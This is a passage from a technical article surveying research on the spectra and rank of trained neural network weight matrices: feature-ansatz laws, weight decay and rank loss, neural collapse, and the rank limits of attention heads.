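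Guth and colleagues tested this by multiplying each trained matrix by the inverse square root of a covariance estimated from 50 networks, which removes the learned covariance. (A covariance estimated from that one matrix would make all the singular values equal, so the test would be meaningless.) If the neurons were independent Gaussian draws, the result should follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Only 2 per cent of the eigenvalues lay outside the law's range in layer 2, 4 per cent in layer 4 and 8 per cent in layer 6. Before the correction, more than a quarter could lie outside it in layer 6. This is good evidence that most of the misfit in these networks came from correlations among each neuron's weights. It doesn't establish that the neurons are exactly Gaussian or independent, since many other matrices follow the same law.

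They also tracked how the weights reached this state. For each leading direction of the final covariance, they treated the components of a layer's 512 neurons along it as a vector. During training these vectors grew longer but hardly changed direction, so a neuron that started with a relatively large component along a useful direction still had one at the end. Training had roughly multiplied the starting weight matrix by C^(1/2), and multiplying every neuron's weights by the same matrix leaves independent neurons independent. In the single linear layer, by contrast, the starting weights faded along each direction as the layer learned it.

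Guth and colleagues cite a proof that neurons in a very wide network with one hidden layer stay independent for any fixed training time, and another result suggesting that they become dependent if training continues without limit. The neurons would then have complementary roles, making the network more efficient than one with independently drawn neurons.

### Projecting weights onto the data's main directions

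The learned covariances were approximately low-rank. In a smaller scattering network with three hidden layers, Guth and colleagues could project the weights of a 128-neuron layer onto about 30 directions without losing accuracy. The leading eigenvalues of the weight covariance fell exponentially. The rest formed a Marchenko-Pastur tail left over from the random initialization, so the matrix kept its hard rank. In two networks trained on ImageNet, the scale of the exponential decay grew with depth, from about 10 directions to about 60.

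This made it possible to test how well the activations alone predict the directions that matter. In the seven-layer network, the researchers projected one layer's weights onto a growing number of directions from three sets: the leading eigenvectors of the weight covariance, the leading eigenvectors of the activation covariance, and random perpendicular directions. The weight eigenvectors capture as much of the weight variance as any set of the same size can. The activation eigenvectors came close to that maximum, much closer than the random directions did, and preserved accuracy nearly as well as the weight eigenvectors.

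Unlike the maximum overlap, this test keeps the eigenvectors in order, so it shows that large weights corresponded to high-variance directions in the inputs. The activation directions captured the most weight variance in the early layers and less in deeper ones, where Guth and colleagues conclude that the labels become more important.

### Directions that matter for the output

The activation covariance contains no information about the task. A different matrix measures how strongly the network's output responds to each input direction. Let f be the output and ∇f the list of its derivatives with respect to the layer's input x. The average gradient outer product over n examples is

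A = (1/n) (∇f(x⁽¹⁾)∇f(x⁽¹⁾)ᵀ + … + ∇f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)∇f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)ᵀ)

(A no longer stands for a rotation here.) For any unit vector z, the number zᵀAz is the mean squared change in the output per unit of movement along z. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that WᵀW becomes proportional to A in every layer of a trained network. Later versions of this law allow a power:

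WᵀW ∝ A^α

The evidence comes mainly from correlations between the entries of the two matrices. For four networks that classified photos of faces by features such as smiles and neckties, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. On 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation in networks with five hidden layers was above 0.85. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW, which removes much of the random part that would lower the correlation.

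Their image experiments show how much this matrix can differ from the activation covariance. The weights reflected the features the networks used, which were neither the main variation in the images nor the features a person would choose. One network was trained to distinguish trucks from planes after a small star was added to one corner of each picture, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star pattern covered 56 of the 9,216 pixels, but the first layer learned to rely only on it. In another network, trained to detect lipstick, both WᵀW and A emphasised the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.

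The law does not explain why the network learned those features, because A is computed from the trained network. In Watanabe and colleagues' two-layer linear network, the first layer pointed along the data's main direction before it turned towards the target. The output depended on whichever direction the first layer pointed along, so A pointed the same way as WᵀW in both phases, but the activation covariance matched the weights closely only in the first phase.

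### How much of the agreement is automatic?

Some agreement between WᵀW and A would occur without any training. The output depends on x only through Wx, so the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀg, where g lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of Wx. It follows that

A = WᵀKW

where K is the average of ggᵀ. If K is proportional to the identity, A is exactly proportional to WᵀW, whatever the weights are. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, show that the correlation between WᵀW and A amounts to an alignment between these output sensitivities and the left singular vectors of W. They trace the alignment to the weight changes that gradient descent makes.

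An untrained network provides a useful baseline, because a correlation of 0.9 after training is much less impressive if it was nearly as high before training. In a five-layer linear network from *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025), the cosine similarity between WᵀW and A^(1/5) was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards.

In deep linear networks, the law holds exactly under suitable conditions, with a power that depends on depth. If a network with L layers amplifies an input direction by s, and the layers are balanced, meaning that they share the amplification equally, each layer contributes s^(1/L). The corresponding eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ is then s^(2/L), while that of A is s², so α must be 1/L. For example, if a two-layer network amplifies two directions by 4 and 1, W₁ᵀW₁ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues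 16 and 1. Tansley and colleagues prove that balanced layers satisfy the law throughout training under gradient flow. With weight decay, layers that start unbalanced approach the law exponentially fast.

### Where the gradient law fails

With nonlinearities, the law can fail for every power. Tansley and colleagues give a small example in which the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and the inputs fall equally often in each quadrant. A network with two hidden neurons can represent it exactly by giving each neuron one input, so that WᵀW is the identity. But both derivatives equal 1 whenever both inputs are positive, and A becomes

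¼ × (2 1; 1 2)

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, and no positive power makes them equal. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of this matrix and those of the identity is exactly 1, because one can turn the first into the second by subtracting a constant from every entry and rescaling. A high correlation of the kind that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report is thus compatible with a clear failure of proportionality.

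The law can fail much more badly when the data are very uneven. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with inputs that almost always equalled (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate A. But the weights for x₃ and x₄ have to be larger, because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂ and weight decay keeps all other weights small. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and A was below 0.068. The activation covariance would have predicted WᵀW better here, since x₃ and x₄ account for about 70 per cent of the variance in the inputs. The researchers designed this dataset to make the law fail, so the result is little evidence of how often it fails in practice.

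They also derive an identity that does hold exactly, in any layer, once training with weight decay has converged. At that point the gradient of the loss cancels the pull of the penalty. With δ for the error signals and λ for the strength of weight decay, the outer-product rule gives

W = −(1/λ) × the average of δxᵀ

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × the average of (Wᵀδ)xᵀ

The vector Wᵀδ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs. The identity therefore combines the inputs with these derivatives, whereas the activation covariance uses only the inputs and A uses only the derivatives of the output.

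Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that at the end of training, this formula generally matched WᵀW better than A did in ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The match was poor for most of training and improved sharply near the end, as one would expect from a condition for convergence. The identity therefore describes the weights at the end of training but doesn't explain how they get there.

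### Attention heads and low-variance directions

Attention gives a case where useful directions can differ systematically from the most variable ones. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their activations on either side of a single matrix, the product of its query and key matrices. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, treat each activation as a sum of feature vectors. They consider a head that should respond only when one particular feature is present in the first token and another in the second. After training, they prove, the product matrix has rank one, and its left singular vector is proportional to

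Σ⁻¹x₁

where x₁ is now the first token's relevant feature and Σ is the sum of the outer products of all the features that can occur in that token. If features occur independently and equally often, with the same spread of strengths, Σ is proportional to the activation covariance.

Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond only to the first. The formula gives a singular vector along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the second feature, so the head does not respond to it. The activations vary most along the sum of the two features. The singular vector's overlap with that direction is only 0.45, while its overlap with the least variable direction is 0.89. The maximum-overlap measure would therefore be 0.89, which looks like a close match with the data even though the head has learned to discount the data's main correlation. Fisher's discriminant also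 discounted the main correlation in the example of a single neuron separating two classes.

When the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is proportional to the identity and the singular vector matches the feature. Franco and colleagues also simulated a network that learned its features and its attention head together. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the two relevant features became perpendicular to all the others during training, which reduced interference and let the singular vectors match those two features. In a larger simulation with 20 relevant pairs, all the pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs that the head had to weight more heavily had larger singular values.

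The features of real language models are not directly observable, so Franco and colleagues tested for alignment indirectly. If singular vectors match features, only a few singular vectors should contribute to any one attention score. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. It supports the idea that singular vectors match features the model uses, but it doesn't show whether those features are high-variance directions in the activations.

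## What makes a trained layer lose rank?

In rank collapse, the sixth type of spectrum in Martin and Mahoney's scheme, one or a few very large eigenvalues dominate and most of the others fall to zero. In most of the trained layers described so far, by contrast, some directions have grown strong but none has disappeared. Martin and Mahoney predicted that rank collapse would result from over-regularisation, meaning constraints on the weights that are too strong. In their small AlexNet, an ordinary weight penalty of 0.0001 lowered the stable rank and the entropy. They produced rank collapse with what they call extreme weight-norm regularisation.

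They also looked for lost directions in published networks. Of 24 dense layers from ImageNet classifiers, six had a smallest singular value near zero, and in four of those it was below 0.00001. These six layers lost between one eigenvalue and 15 per cent of their eigenvalues. All 82 layers from language networks kept full hard rank. The six affected layers don't belong to the rank-collapse type, because they kept at least 85 per cent of their directions and their spectra were heavy-tailed.

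Independent weights would not have produced these zeros in a layer with more rows than columns (Q above 1). The Marchenko-Pastur law puts the lower edge of the eigenvalues at σ²(1 − 1/√Q)², which is positive for every such Q. For a 4096 by 1000 layer with unit variance, it is 0.26. The law has a spike of eigenvalues at zero when Q is below 1, because a matrix with more columns than rows cannot have full column rank. In describing rank collapse, Martin and Mahoney mistakenly write that the spike appears when Q is above 1, which contradicts their own formula for the lower edge. In their survey, they use the correct condition and treat a smallest singular value near zero as a departure from the law. Since a layer with Q above 1 starts with full column rank, something in training must reduce it.

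### Directions that the gradient does not reach

Gradient descent alone rarely removes a direction completely. The trained matrix is the starting matrix plus all the updates, so even if the updates have low rank, the random start still supplies the other directions. Weight decay gets rid of this remainder. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, one step with learning rate η changes W to

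(1 − ηλ)W − ηG

where G is the gradient of the loss on the current batch. Any part of W that G never touches shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step, until it is too small to measure.

In the last layer of a softmax classifier, the loss gradient leaves one direction unchanged. The error signals of the classes sum to zero for every example, so the gradient doesn't change the sum, over all classes, of the weights on a given input. Weight decay shrinks these sums towards zero, and the layer loses one rank if it has at least as many inputs as classes. This may explain the smallest rank loss in the survey, a single eigenvalue.

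Inactive neurons could explain larger drops in rank. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every training example, its error signal is zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient updates and weight decay shrinks them toward zero. In a layer with fewer neurons than inputs, each such neuron can reduce the layer's rank by one.

The inputs can also limit the rank. Weights in directions orthogonal to every input receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them toward zero, and the layer's rank ends up no higher than the number of independent directions the inputs span. Correlated inputs have a milder effect. In the earlier linear layer with two correlated inputs, training with weight decay of λ = 1 kept little of the target along the difference between the inputs. The trained weights have an effective rank of only about 1.45, compared with about 2 for the target.

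### Small batches and weight decay

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, combine weight decay with the fact that the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Applying the step above m times gives

W(t) = (1 − ηλ)^m W(t − m) − η[G(t − 1) + (1 − ηλ)G(t − 2) + … + (1 − ηλ)^(m−1) G(t − m)]

The bracket contains m gradients, so its rank is at most mB. The other term is the matrix from m steps ago, shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^m. If m is large enough to make this term small, the weights are close to a matrix of rank at most mB. The table shows how many steps it takes to shrink the old matrix to 1 per cent of its original size.

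| ηλ | Batch size B | Steps m | Bound on rank, mB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 458 | 458 |
| 0.0016 | 6 | 2,876 | 17,256 |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 92,101 | 11.8 million |

In the first case, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons can use only about a ninth of its directions, apart from the 1 per cent remainder. In the last case, the bound is in the millions, which is too large to constrain any real layer.

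The derivation needs no assumptions about the data and doesn't require training to have converged. To express the remainder as a fraction of the current weights, Galanti and colleagues also assume that the norm of the weight matrix converges, which they confirmed in their experiments. The bound is for dense layers that receive one input vector per example. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many patches of an image, which multiplies the bound by the number of patches. In a transformer, each token supplies an input, so B must be the number of tokens. The usual optimisers for transformers, Adam and AdamW, also divide each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. This can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank update, in which case the argument no longer applies.

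The middle row of the table is a network that Galanti and colleagues trained to show that the bound can be informative. (Their penalty lacks the factor of ½, so their λ of 0.008 and learning rate of 0.1 correspond to ηλ = 0.0016 here.) At a tolerance of 1 per cent, the bound allows 17,256 directions, more than the 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer. At 30 per cent, their version of the bound limits the rank to about 7,100. But a random square matrix of this width lies within 30 per cent of a matrix of rank about 6,200, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. An untrained layer would therefore satisfy the bound too, so the bound is not evidence that this network lost rank.

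Their measurements are better evidence. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while varying one setting at a time, and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered this count. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. The results were similar in several other architectures, including a small vision transformer, and on other image datasets.

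Martin and Mahoney, in contrast, found that smaller batches lowered the stable rank without any weight penalty. The findings are compatible because the stable rank can fall without the layer losing any directions. The number of nonzero singular values falls only when directions disappear, which requires the random initial weights to fade.

In each layer of ResNet-18 and another image network, VGG-16, the singular values formed a group of large values and a group of small ones. The number of values in each group hardly depended on the batch size, but the small values were smaller when the batches were smaller. The lower rank counts therefore seem to come mainly from small values dropping below the cutoff.

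### When each class collapses to a point

Even the gradient from a very large batch has low rank if the layer's inputs are nearly all alike. This happens in many classifiers that continue training after they have fitted the training data. The last hidden layer's activations for all the images in a class converge to a single point. The points for different classes end up equally far from their common center, with equal angles between every pair, and the weights of the last layer line up with them. Researchers call this neural collapse. With three classes the points form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane, and with ten classes they span nine dimensions.

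Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) prove in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, reaches this arrangement. Their proof assumes a special family of starting weights and a simplified model without weight decay, in which training can place the features anywhere. In this model, training never changes the component that raises all class scores equally, which weight decay would remove.

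Collapsed features also limit the rank of the weights, as Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, show. As in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' identity, a layer that has converged under weight decay satisfies

W = −(1/λ)G

with G now the gradient over the whole training set. Suppose the inputs to a layer have collapsed to K points, and all the examples at each point have the same label. Examples at the same point then contribute identical outer products to G. The gradient therefore has rank at most K, and so does W. The same holds for every later layer. In a ten-class problem, a late layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons would have a hard rank of at most 10.

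Real features never collapse exactly. For this case, Zangrando and colleagues prove that the distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most

(M/λ) × (mean squared distance of the examples from their cluster centres)

where each example is represented by its features together with its label. The number M, which is not the number of columns here, measures how sharply the gradient curves as the features and labels vary. The distance is squared because deviations on opposite sides of a centre cancel to first order. If the examples move to half their distance from the centres, the bound falls to a quarter, provided that M stays the same. Early layers often receive features that have not collapsed, so the theorem may not restrict them at all.

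The theorem shows what follows from collapse, but not that training always leads to it. Zangrando and colleagues also prove that from almost any starting point that fits the data, the loss can decrease continuously along some path to a collapsed network, though gradient descent need not follow that path.

The number of classes is only an upper limit on the rank. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, followed by four dense layers. The images of each class still collapsed to a point, but the ten class means spanned only five or six dimensions. These networks reached a lower regularised loss than the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse would have given. Fewer dimensions can be enough because the classes don't have to be at equal angles. For example, a linear classifier can tell apart ten points spaced around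 a circle, which span only two dimensions.

Networks that predict numbers instead of classes behave similarly. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026), eight-layer networks learned to control simulated robots by imitation, and image networks predicted a driver's speed and steering angle or a person's age. In the layers nearest the output, almost all the variation in the features lay in as many directions as there were numbers to predict, such as two for speed and steering. The strongest input directions of the weights lined up with these feature directions. Rangamani and Unal found that this kind of collapse required weight decay. They compared only the strongest directions of the weights, so the alignment doesn't show that the weaker ones had disappeared.

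### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Weight decay on a single matrix does not favour low rank by itself. In a linear layer with whitened inputs, it shrinks every direction by the same proportion. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) explain in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that the effect changes when the network uses two matrices only through their product.

Suppose the product ABᵀ amplifies a direction by p = ab, where A contributes the factor a and B contributes b. The penalty for this direction is λ(a² + b²)/2, which is smallest when a = b = √p, where it equals λp. For a single matrix the penalty would be λp²/2, which is negligible for a weak direction. For the product, the minimum penalty is λ per unit of p, however weak the direction is. The minimum penalties for all directions add up to λ times the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, which is the sum of its singular values.

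If the loss is (s − p)²/2 and s is the strength of the pattern in the data, a single matrix ends at p = s/(1 + λ). A product ends at s − λ, or at zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.5:

| Strength in the data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by one matrix | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Learned by a product of two | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The single matrix keeps all five directions, but the product loses two. Both factors lose them too, because each factor's singular values end up as the square roots of the product's.

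With λ above 1.0, the product would shrink to zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar progression in trained networks. Weight decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices while preserving their top singular values, and too much of it shrank whole matrices to zero.

The penalty begins to favour low rank well before training converges. Under gradient flow, the loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only weight decay shrinks their difference, which falls as e^(−2λt). Once the difference is close to zero, the penalty on the two factors is practically the nuclear norm. With λ = 0.1, the value Kobayashi and colleagues give for GPT-3 and LLaMA, and a learning rate of 0.0003, the difference would shrink by a factor of e about every 17,000 steps. This is only a rough guide, since language models don't train by plain gradient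 flow.

An attention head contains two products of weight matrices. One multiplies the query and key matrices, and the other multiplies the value matrix and that head's part of the attention-output matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay substantially lowered the rank of both products, even when the network saw each example only once. They also found signs of the effect in the published weights of LLaMA 2 and a vision transformer. In language models, the lower rank could harm performance, and a separate weight-decay setting for the attention layers gave better results.

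These findings seem to conflict with Staats and colleagues' measurements, in which the attention-output matrices of three language models looked almost random while many value matrices had large outliers. If the value and output matrices are balanced, they should have the same singular values. But the balance applies within each head, and Staats and colleagues analysed the matrices of all heads together. If several heads read from the same input directions and write to different output directions, the combined value matrix can have outliers that the combined output matrix lacks. Comparing the singular values head by head would show whether the matrices are balanced.

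### Depth

A linear network with L layers amplifies a direction by s with the smallest sum of squared weights when each layer amplifies it by s^(1/L). That sum is L s^(2/L). The table compares this sum for a network that puts a total strength of 4 into one direction and one that spreads it over four directions.

| Layers L | One direction of strength 4 | Four directions of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
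| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 32 |

With one layer, the weight decay penalty is smaller when the same total strength is spread over more directions. With two layers the penalty is the same either way, and in deeper networks it is smaller when fewer directions are used. Depth also flattens the spectrum of each layer, as in Saxe and colleagues' networks, so a deep network can have layers of low hard rank in which no single direction dominates.

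Depth can also favour low rank without weight decay. Galanti and colleagues list earlier theorems that show this. In one, a deep linear classifier is trained by gradient flow with the logistic loss on two linearly separable classes, and every layer approaches rank one. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they grow without limit and the random initial weights become negligible in comparison. In a related theorem, the network has nonlinear lower layers and several linear layers on top, and the top layers approach rank one. Both results describe the limit of very long training, and a practical run may stop far from it.

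Depth can also cause output rank collapse before training. When an input passes through many random layers, each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) explains that the product of many random Gaussian matrices, rescaled to constant size, approaches a rank-one matrix even though each individual matrix has full rank. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not prevent this collapse in very deep networks unless each layer's contribution shrinks with depth. Batch normalisation prevents it by rescaling each neuron's activations across the batch.

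Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, looked for this kind of collapse in 4,084 training runs of small networks on synthetic tasks. In 27 per cent of the runs, the outputs of at least one layer were practically one-dimensional and stayed that way. This was more common in deeper networks and rarer in those with residual connections. Most of these runs had already collapsed by the first recorded epoch, so training probably failed to undo an early collapse rather than causing a later one.

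They measured activations, not weights, but rank collapse in activations can lead to rank collapse in weights. If all the inputs to a layer are multiples of one vector, every outer product in its gradient has the same row direction, so the update has rank one. Weight decay would then shrink the layer's weights in the other directions for as long as its inputs stayed collapsed.

### Does the correlation length of the data matter?

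In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) varied the correlations in the training data. They generated two datasets of 64-token sequences from a vocabulary of 16, choosing each token at random with probabilities that depended on the one before. The correlation length, which is the number of steps over which the correlation between tokens falls by a factor of e, was 1.2 in one dataset and 6.7 in the other. For each dataset, they trained a network with six residual blocks and no attention to predict masked tokens, and measured the effective rank of each block's outputs.

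| | Effective rank entering the first block | Effective rank after the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation length 1.2, before training | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Correlation length 1.2, after training | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Correlation length 6.7, after training | 11.2 | No overall fall (8 to 11 across the blocks) |

With the short correlation length, the effective rank after the third block had fallen from 15.5 to about 8 by step 8,000 of 10,000, then dropped sharply to 3.4. With the long correlation length, the rank appeared to collapse only when Haggi-Mani and Rish averaged the tokens in each sequence before measuring it. Sequences from this dataset tend to stay among a few tokens for a long time, so their averages fall into a few groups even if the network compresses nothing.

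Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network keeps the directions relevant to the task and discards the rest, but their design doesn't support this. The network processes each position separately, so it cannot use neighbouring tokens to predict a masked one. It receives every masked token as the same vector of zeros, and the loss counts only the masked positions. At best it can learn how common each token is, as they acknowledge, and that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens.

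The two datasets also differ in those token frequencies. The tokens are almost equally common in the dataset with short correlations, but in the other their frequencies are as uneven as if only about nine of the 16 were in regular use. This difference could affect what the network learns, whereas the correlation length can affect it only through random variation between batches. The experiment therefore doesn't show that longer correlations preserve rank. It also doesn't measure the weights, which could have kept their full rank in both networks. Comparing two datasets with the same token frequencies but different correlation lengths would separate the two explanations.

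## What can a low-rank layer no longer compute?

A layer that has lost rank gives the same output for some inputs that a full-rank layer could tell apart. This follows from the singular value decomposition. If W has hard rank r, only r of its terms remain:

Wx = ν₁(v₁·x)u₁ + … + ν_r(v_r·x)u_r

The input x affects Wx only through the r numbers v₁·x, …, v_r·x. Adding a vector z that is perpendicular to v₁, …, v_r changes none of them, so W(x + z) = Wx however long z is. The bias and nonlinearity then act on the same values, so the layer's output is the same for x and x + z. If later layers receive input only from this layer, their outputs are also the same.

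If every neuron in a layer with two inputs has incoming weights that are a multiple of (1, 1), the layer responds only to the sum of its inputs. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) then give the same output, so the network can't compute which input is larger. Similarly, in a layer with 4,096 inputs and rank 256, changing the input along any of 3,840 perpendicular directions doesn't change the output.

### Free parameters and linear regions

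A low-rank matrix also has fewer numbers to adjust. Any N by M matrix of rank r is a product AB, where A is N by r and B is r by M. The two factors have r(N + M) entries, but different factors can give the same product: for any invertible r by r matrix R, replacing A with AR and B with R⁻¹B changes nothing. R has r² entries, which leaves

r(N + M − r)

free parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix:

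| Rank r | Free parameters | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.03 million | 12% |
| 1,024 | 7.34 million | 44% |
| 2,048 | 12.58 million | 75% |
| 4,096 | 16.78 million | 100% |

A matrix that has lost half its rank still has three quarters of its free parameters.

In a ReLU layer, rank also limits how many linear pieces the layer can join together. Each neuron switches on where its input wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. The boundaries of all the neurons divide the input space into regions, and within each region the layer computes one linear function plus a constant. If the weight matrix has rank 2, only two coordinates of the input matter, and the boundaries are lines in a plane. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points. These cut it into k pieces, each of which splits one region in two. Ten neurons therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. For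 N neurons and rank r, the maximum is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, r)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons from N. With ten neurons this is 11 at rank 1, 56 at rank 2, 638 at rank 5 and 1,024 at rank 10, where every combination of neurons being on or off can occur. The count depends on the biases too. Without them, all the lines pass through the origin, and a rank-2 layer with ten neurons has at most 20 regions.

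### What softens the limit

A nonlinearity can spread a few input directions over many output dimensions. For example, if ten ReLU neurons have the same incoming weights w but biases of −1, −2, …, −10, their weight matrix has rank 1. As w·x rises from 0 to 11, the neurons switch on one after another, and their outputs trace a path that bends into all ten dimensions. The next layer can combine these outputs into a complicated function of w·x, but the result still depends on x only through w·x, so the nonlinearity has raised the rank of the outputs without recovering the lost information.

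A residual connection preserves the information a low-rank layer ignores, because it adds the layer's input to its output. A later layer can then use that information. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a proof that the outputs of a stack of attention layers alone lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, and says this underlines the importance of residual connections.

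Sometimes the lost directions don't matter. Rangamani and Unal trained a ten-layer network to predict ten numbers that depended on only two directions of a 20-dimensional input. In the collapsed layers, the features had the same stable rank as the targets and varied almost entirely along two directions. In another test, the targets were four measured runtimes of the same computer program. These were so closely correlated that they amounted to a single target, and the features collapsed to one direction.

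A low-rank layer can be harmless near the output but not near the input. For example, a single runtime may depend on all 14 input variables. A rank-1 first layer would reduce them to one weighted sum before the nonlinearities could combine them. Near the output, the network has already computed the runtime and has only that one number to pass on.

### Why low stable rank is different

The earlier matrix with one singular value of 30 and 99 equal to 1 has a stable rank of only 1.1, but it still maps different inputs to different outputs. A later layer could amplify the weak directions thirtyfold to match the strong one, provided that rounding errors haven't obscured the information in them.

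Dropping the weak directions has a limited cost. Let W_k be the matrix that keeps only the k largest singular values. The output then changes by

(W − W_k)x = ν_{k+1}(v_{k+1}·x)u_{k+1} + … + ν_M(v_M·x)u_M

The vectors u are perpendicular, so the squared length of this sum is the sum of the squares νᵢ²(vᵢ·x)². None of the singular values in it exceeds ν_{k+1}, and therefore

|Wx − W_k x| ≤ ν_{k+1}|x|

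No other matrix of rank k has a smaller worst-case error. In the example, keeping only one direction causes an error at most as long as the input, while the full output can be 30 times as long as the input.

But the error can be large relative to the output for some inputs. An input of length 10 with equal components along all 100 directions gives an output of length 31.6, and keeping only v₁ gives an error of length 9.9, almost a third of the output. If the input is perpendicular to v₁, the whole output is lost. A stable rank near one therefore doesn't mean one direction is enough. The effect on a trained network also depends on which inputs it receives and how much later layers amplify the error.

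### The rank of an attention head

The architecture limits the rank of some layers before training begins. An attention head scores pairs of tokens with the product of its query and key matrices, W_QᵀW_K. Both matrices are d by D, where d is the head dimension and D is the width of the model, so their product is a D by D matrix with a rank of at most d. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) identified this limit and proposed making d as large as the length of the input sequence. According to *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024), most transformers still use a d of 64 to 128, although D has grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in LLaMA. With d = 128 and D = 8,192, a head's scores are unaffected by at least 8,064 independent directions in each token's vector.

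A layer usually has about D/d heads, which together can cover every direction. Amsel and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough. Their task is to find which of several candidate vectors is closest to a given vector y, when all the vectors have length 1. Since

|x − y|² = 2 − 2x·y

the closest candidate has the largest dot product with y. A single full-rank head can find it if W_QᵀW_K is a large multiple of the identity. A narrow head registers on average only d/D of the squared difference between two random candidates, so it often prefers the wrong one. Adding the scores of D/d heads would recover the full dot product, but each head converts its scores into attention weights before the layer adds the results. Even with two candidates, the number of narrow heads needed for a relative squared error of ε grows at least like D/d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, when D is large.

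In experiments, standard transformers learned the task easily with full-rank heads but had difficulty with low-rank ones. Even replacing one full-rank head with two of half the rank made performance much worse. When there are few candidates, adding a second, nonlinear layer can get around the limit with a manageable number of heads, but Amsel and colleagues conjecture that long contexts require full rank. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) found a similar limit in in-context regression, where a model infers a numerical relationship from examples in its input. Transformers of several sizes failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the examples.

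The vectors in Amsel and colleagues' proof are spread evenly over all directions, which makes the task especially hard for a low-rank head. Activations in language models are spread less evenly. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) measured the queries and keys in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 128-dimensional heads, and found that about 50 to 60 dimensions held 90 per cent of the variance. *DimPO* (2026) reduced the query and key dimension in up to half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and kept about 95 per cent of its score on a retrieval test with short contexts. Heads in much of a typical model therefore seem to have more dimensions than they need, although directions with little variance can still matter for particular tasks.

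Long contexts are a harder test. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained language models that differed only in how they divided a fixed number of attention parameters among heads. In the layers that attend to the whole context, the 3-billion-parameter models had 32 heads of dimension 128, 16 of dimension 256 or 8 of dimension 512. The retrieval scores below are out of 100 and averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

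| Model and test | d = 128 | d = 256 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, retrieval | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| 3 billion, retrieval | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| 3 billion after fine-tuning, retrieval | 48.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| 3 billion after fine-tuning, short tasks | 49.7 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

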